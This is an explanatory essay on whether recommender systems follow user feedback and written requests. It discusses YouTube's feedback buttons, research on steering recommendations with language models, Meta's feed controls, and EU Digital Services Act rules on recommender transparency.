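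They compared RED-REC with a chat panel that used the same language model but waited for the user to begin, with 14 people in each group. Seven of the people given this panel did not open it in the first five minutes. Four of them said they didn't know what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. RED-REC's users rated the effort at 2.74 out of 7, compared with 4.52 in the other group, and browsed posts from an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1.

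RED-REC itself mixed new categories into the feed once people had picked a direction, which makes the difference in categories less impressive. It also offered ready-made replies, which the waiting panel lacked, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from prompting users first. Perceived control was about the same in both groups (5.14 and 4.89), but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Everyone tried the system once, in a laboratory, on feeds the researchers had deliberately made repetitive.

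Not knowing what to ask for explains little about why so few customers used Amazon's feature, because someone who bought a pram as a gift knows what is wrong with the recommendations and only has to identify the pram. But asking customers directly would help with the two obstacles that the Amazon survey documents best, finding the control and making the effort to use it. A shop could ask, soon after the sale, whether the pram was a gift. It would have to ask sparingly. Nine of Xie and Qi's 12 interviewees preferred a prompt after several minutes of browsing, and one compared a system that commented after every refresh to "someone looking over my shoulder".

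## Do recommender systems do what users tell them?

The experiment by Hijikata and colleagues suggested that a control with no effect can be worse than no control, presumably because people notice that nothing changes or feel they have wasted their effort. A broken control is harder to spot on a live platform because the feed changes every time it reloads. Someone who rejects a video and sees a similar one a week later can't tell whether the click failed or whether they would have seen more such videos without it. Finding out requires comparing users whose clicks reach the platform with users whose clicks don't.

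### What YouTube's buttons prevented

In 2022, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made this comparison on YouTube. For *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined which of four kinds of feedback a click sent to YouTube. In the control group, a click sent no feedback.

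Mozilla then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged which videos were similar. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Mozilla concluded that none of the buttons really works. That seems fair for "Not interested" but harsh for "Don't recommend channel", which is meant to remove only one channel, not similar videos from others. YouTube objected more broadly, replying that its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. This explains the low figures, but YouTube also largely conceded Mozilla's point, since many people who click "Not interested" probably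 expect fewer videos on the same subject.

A later audit gave a very different figure for the same button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* describes this audit as well as the survey of YouTube users. Automated accounts each watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to stop YouTube from recommending more. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

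Both results can be right. The automated accounts had short histories and rejected the topic repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept watching whatever they liked. If a click is one piece of evidence among many, it will count for far more in a new profile than in one built up over years. The audits also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for videos similar to a particular rejected one and the automated tests covered a whole topic.

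### Turning a sentence into a score

A button can express that a video is unwelcome, but not why. Language models make it possible to accept the reason in plain words. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way to add such requests to an ordinary recommender. They start from the usual practice of scoring each item by a weighted sum of signals, such as the predicted chance that a user will like it or comment on it. They then add one more term:

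$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\,v(u,i,r)$$

$f_k(u,i)$ is the value of signal $k$ for user $u$ and item $i$, and $w_k$ is the signal's weight. The new term $v(u,i,r)$ estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request $r$.

Asking a language model for $v$ for every item would be slow on a large platform, which may have billions of items, so Carroll and colleagues run the language models in advance. One invents requests that users might make, and another judges how well sample films fit them. They then train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on 220,000 of these simulated judgments. One embedding model produces a list for the user's request and the other a list for each film. Combining the two lists as in matrix factorisation approximates the language model's judgment.

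The program can compute the films' embeddings beforehand, so it has to compute only one more for each new request. This makes it practical to search the whole catalogue. A method that only reorders the posts already in a feed cannot help someone who asks for history documentaries when the feed contains none.

In a test on MovieLens data, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of users at random and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. They first applied the best filters they could find for genre and decade. Then a language model, playing the user, compared the current list with the target and wrote up to three successive requests. The requests removed 30% to 45% of the distance that remained after filtering, with larger gains for pairs whose lists had been further apart. This shows how far requests can move a list in favourable conditions, since the simulated user could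 see the target list and few real users have one in mind.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, using the participants' own film ratings. Everyone spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters plus written requests, in varying order. On seven-point scales, requests raised the average score for control from 4.4 to 5.4, for ease of expressing preferences from 3.2 to 6.2 and for satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. Participants did not report significantly more effort with requests. The share of recommended films they had already watched fell from 15% to 5%.

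Both versions had controls, so this is a fairer test than asking people to rate a list they tuned against one they did not. But the participants were film enthusiasts in a short session, and they knew which version had the new feature. Some used the feature in ways that no genre menu allows. One wanted films he and his partner could enjoy together, and another wrote a detailed query and then decided to be vaguer because she did not want "exactly what I want".

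### When the system does not know the dog dies

A request can fail because the recommender cannot identify which items it applies to. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested this with recommenders that use a short written profile of each user. They added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something and checked how the ranking changed. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", from a website where viewers report upsetting scenes.

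They measured how often a film with the feature ranked above a film without it, which would happen half the time in a random order. When the added sentence was a request for less of a genre, this share fell by 6.5 percentage points on average. For content warnings it fell by only 1.7 points, and for "the dog dies" by about 0.1, so someone who wrote that they did not want to see a dog die would have got almost the same list as before.

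The drop for content warnings was small mainly because the language model lacked information about which films had the feature. When Zhou and colleagues supplied that information, the drop grew from 1.7 to 17.2 points, slightly more than for genres with the same help. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and newer ones contain far more information about films. But no model's training data can cover a post uploaded a minute ago, so on a social network the system has to recognise the unwelcome subject from the post itself.

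A faster version of the recommender, which compared the embedding of the profile with the embedding of each film's description, had another fault. When the profile said that the user did *not* want a subject, films about that subject moved up by 4.7 points on average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of the subject, even a negative one, made the profile more similar to films about it. CTRL-Rec also relies on embeddings, but unlike Zhou and colleagues' recommender, it trains them on judgments of whether a film satisfies a request, which should help distinguish requests for a subject from requests to avoid it.

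### A request can be understood and still lose

Even a system that understands a request perfectly may not follow it. Suppose that a user asks for more posts about gardening. Post A is a celebrity quarrel with a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a request match of 0.1. Post B is about pruning roses, with an engagement of 0.5 and a match of 0.6. If the score is engagement + $w$ × match, B ranks first when

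$$0.5 + 0.6w > 0.8 + 0.1w,$$

which means that $w$ must exceed 0.6.

| Weight of the request | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.92 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | B |

With a weight of 0.5, the request cuts A's lead from 0.3 to 0.05, but the user still sees the quarrel first. If the system had failed to recognise the roses as gardening and had also given B a match of 0.1, no weight would have put B on top.

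The platform sets $w$. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms typically choose such weights through A/B tests, showing different versions to random groups of users and comparing the results. If a company compares how long people stay, it will pick the weight that keeps them longest, whether or not that weight is high enough for the requests to prevail. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could easily let users set the balance themselves.

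In their own study they gave requests a weight of 0.995. They describe the method as interpolating between two rankings, so if the weights add up to one, past ratings had almost no effect. The participants' satisfaction was therefore with a system that followed their requests almost completely. Someone using the same feature with a low weight might be no happier than Hijikata's participants. Following requests so closely did not lower engagement in the study. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting, against 14% with filters alone, but the difference was not significant. Clicks on "Interested" in a 30-minute study are a poor measure of how long people would spend on a social network, but the result gives platforms some reason to try higher weights.

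### What Meta lets people ask for

Meta now accepts requests of this kind on Threads. *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that, since February 2026, people can write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. The request adjusts their feed for three days. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. The feature launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

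A request that lasts three days suits Meta's own examples, a live basketball game and a television show the user has not caught up on yet. But someone who wants to permanently see fewer posts about dieting would have to repeat the request in public every three days, and people who worry about privacy are unlikely to do so.

"Your Algorithm" shows users a list of interests that Meta has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing it for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then to the main feed. Users can therefore correct part of their profile directly, as the buyer of the pram would want to.

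Facebook's version also lets users write descriptions in their own words. Citing Meta's engineering blog, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. In the gardening example, if the weight started at 1.0 and later dropped to 0.5, the roses would come first for a while and then the quarrel would return, even though the user had changed nothing.

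Some of Meta's other controls are much more definite. Meta's *User Control*, a list it updated in March 2026, includes the following alongside the newer features:

| Control | What the user can say | What Meta says happens |
|---|---|---|
| Interested / Not interested | A verdict on one recommended post | Its systems "take into account" the feedback |
| Hidden Words | Words or emojis to avoid | It hides posts that contain them |
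| Snooze | No suggested posts | They stop for 30 days |
| Chronological feed | Newest posts from followed accounts first | It rearranges the feed in that order |

The "Not interested" button feeds a signal into the ranking, whereas the other three controls in the table apply a rule. Facebook launched its version in 2022 as "Show less", and Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) records the later change of name. At the launch, Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate* quoted the company as saying the button would "temporarily" lower the ranking score of a post and others like it. The old name described this more accurately, since "less" at least suggested a matter of degree.

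Rules are easier to check but often crude. Meta's example for Hidden Words is a vegetarian who blocks "meat" and "steak". That list would miss a photograph of a steak captioned "Dinner!" and might block a recipe for "meat-free lasagne". A language model could handle both posts correctly, so the most dependable controls don't always match the user's meaning most closely.

### Should a correction expire?

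Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, argues in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that platforms should treat some requests as more than signals. He gives the example of someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep recommending content about the illness. Someone may watch a video to the end out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true, and viewing time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

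Trattner reports that when Meta announced the Facebook controls in October 2026, it promised that recommendations could change within the same session but also explained that Facebook combines instructions with existing signals. This leaves open what happens when later behaviour contradicts an instruction. Suppose the gardener's request has a lasting weight of 0.7, so that the post about roses scores 0.92 and post A scores 0.87. The gardener then lingers over a few celebrity quarrels, and the predicted engagement of post A rises from 0.8 to 0.9. This raises post A's score to 0.97 and returns it to the top, although the request is still in effect.

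Trattner therefore wants every correction to have a defined scope and duration. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a pause should not end because someone reads one related article. Scope matters just as much, because a reader who wants fewer disaster videos may still want to follow the local newspaper and find its disaster coverage through search. Trattner also asks platforms to explain what they will show instead, and would let softer "show less" requests remain adaptive as long as their meaning is clear.

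There are good reasons to treat requests as one signal among several. Carroll and colleagues point out that people state only a small part of what they like, so a system has to learn the rest from behaviour. Someone who asks for gardening posts does not want a feed with nothing else in it. Requests also go out of date, and someone who excluded football during a bad season may forget having done so. A strict rule based on a poor classifier could also hide posts the user would have wanted, without the user ever knowing.

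But these reasons mostly apply to vague requests or requests for more of something, and they are weaker grounds for ignoring an explicit refusal. A system needs other signals to find things the user has not mentioned, but it can leave out a subject the user has named without them. If a user may have forgotten an old exclusion, reminding them of it would be better than quietly dropping it.

The difficulty with classification is more serious, and it affects scope more than duration. A platform can keep a promise to apply a pause for 30 days because that depends only on its own software, but it can't promise that no dog will die in any recommended film unless it knows which films contain a dog's death. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and suggests that the interface show how it has interpreted a request so that the user can correct it. This would help users catch a misread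 request, but it wouldn't reveal that a film had been mislabelled. A platform could at least tell users that an exclusion covers only the items it recognises.

Trattner also proposes testing corrections over time, for instance by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Mozilla's audit recorded such returns. One volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and YouTube was still recommending similar medical stories three months later. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out how long an instruction lasts.

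### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems in two articles. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by most small companies, to explain in plain language in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options users have to modify or influence those parameters. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria for what the system suggests and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.

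Article 27 also requires platforms with several options for ordering information to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, directly and easily from the part of the interface where the ordering takes place. This addresses the problem most of Amazon's customers had in 2016, when the control was on a page they had never found. However, a rule about ordering options may not cover excluding a single purchase.

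Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is not based on profiling. These are services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is an obvious way to comply.

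Neither article requires a platform to follow a user's request. Article 27 requires platforms to describe "any options" for influencing the recommendations, so a platform that offers no options has nothing to describe. A platform that accepts requests must explain their importance if they are among the main parameters, but it does not have to publish the weight it gives them or set that weight above 0.6. Article 38 lets users opt out of profiling but doesn't give them a way to correct the profile. A user who likes their personalised feed except for the disaster videos can switch personalisation off, but would also lose the recommendations they like.

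The Commission has gone further for children. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, as Trattner describes them, recommend complete and permanent feed resets, along with feedback that has swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors. Trattner would like to extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, and sees an opportunity in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law the Commission is still preparing.
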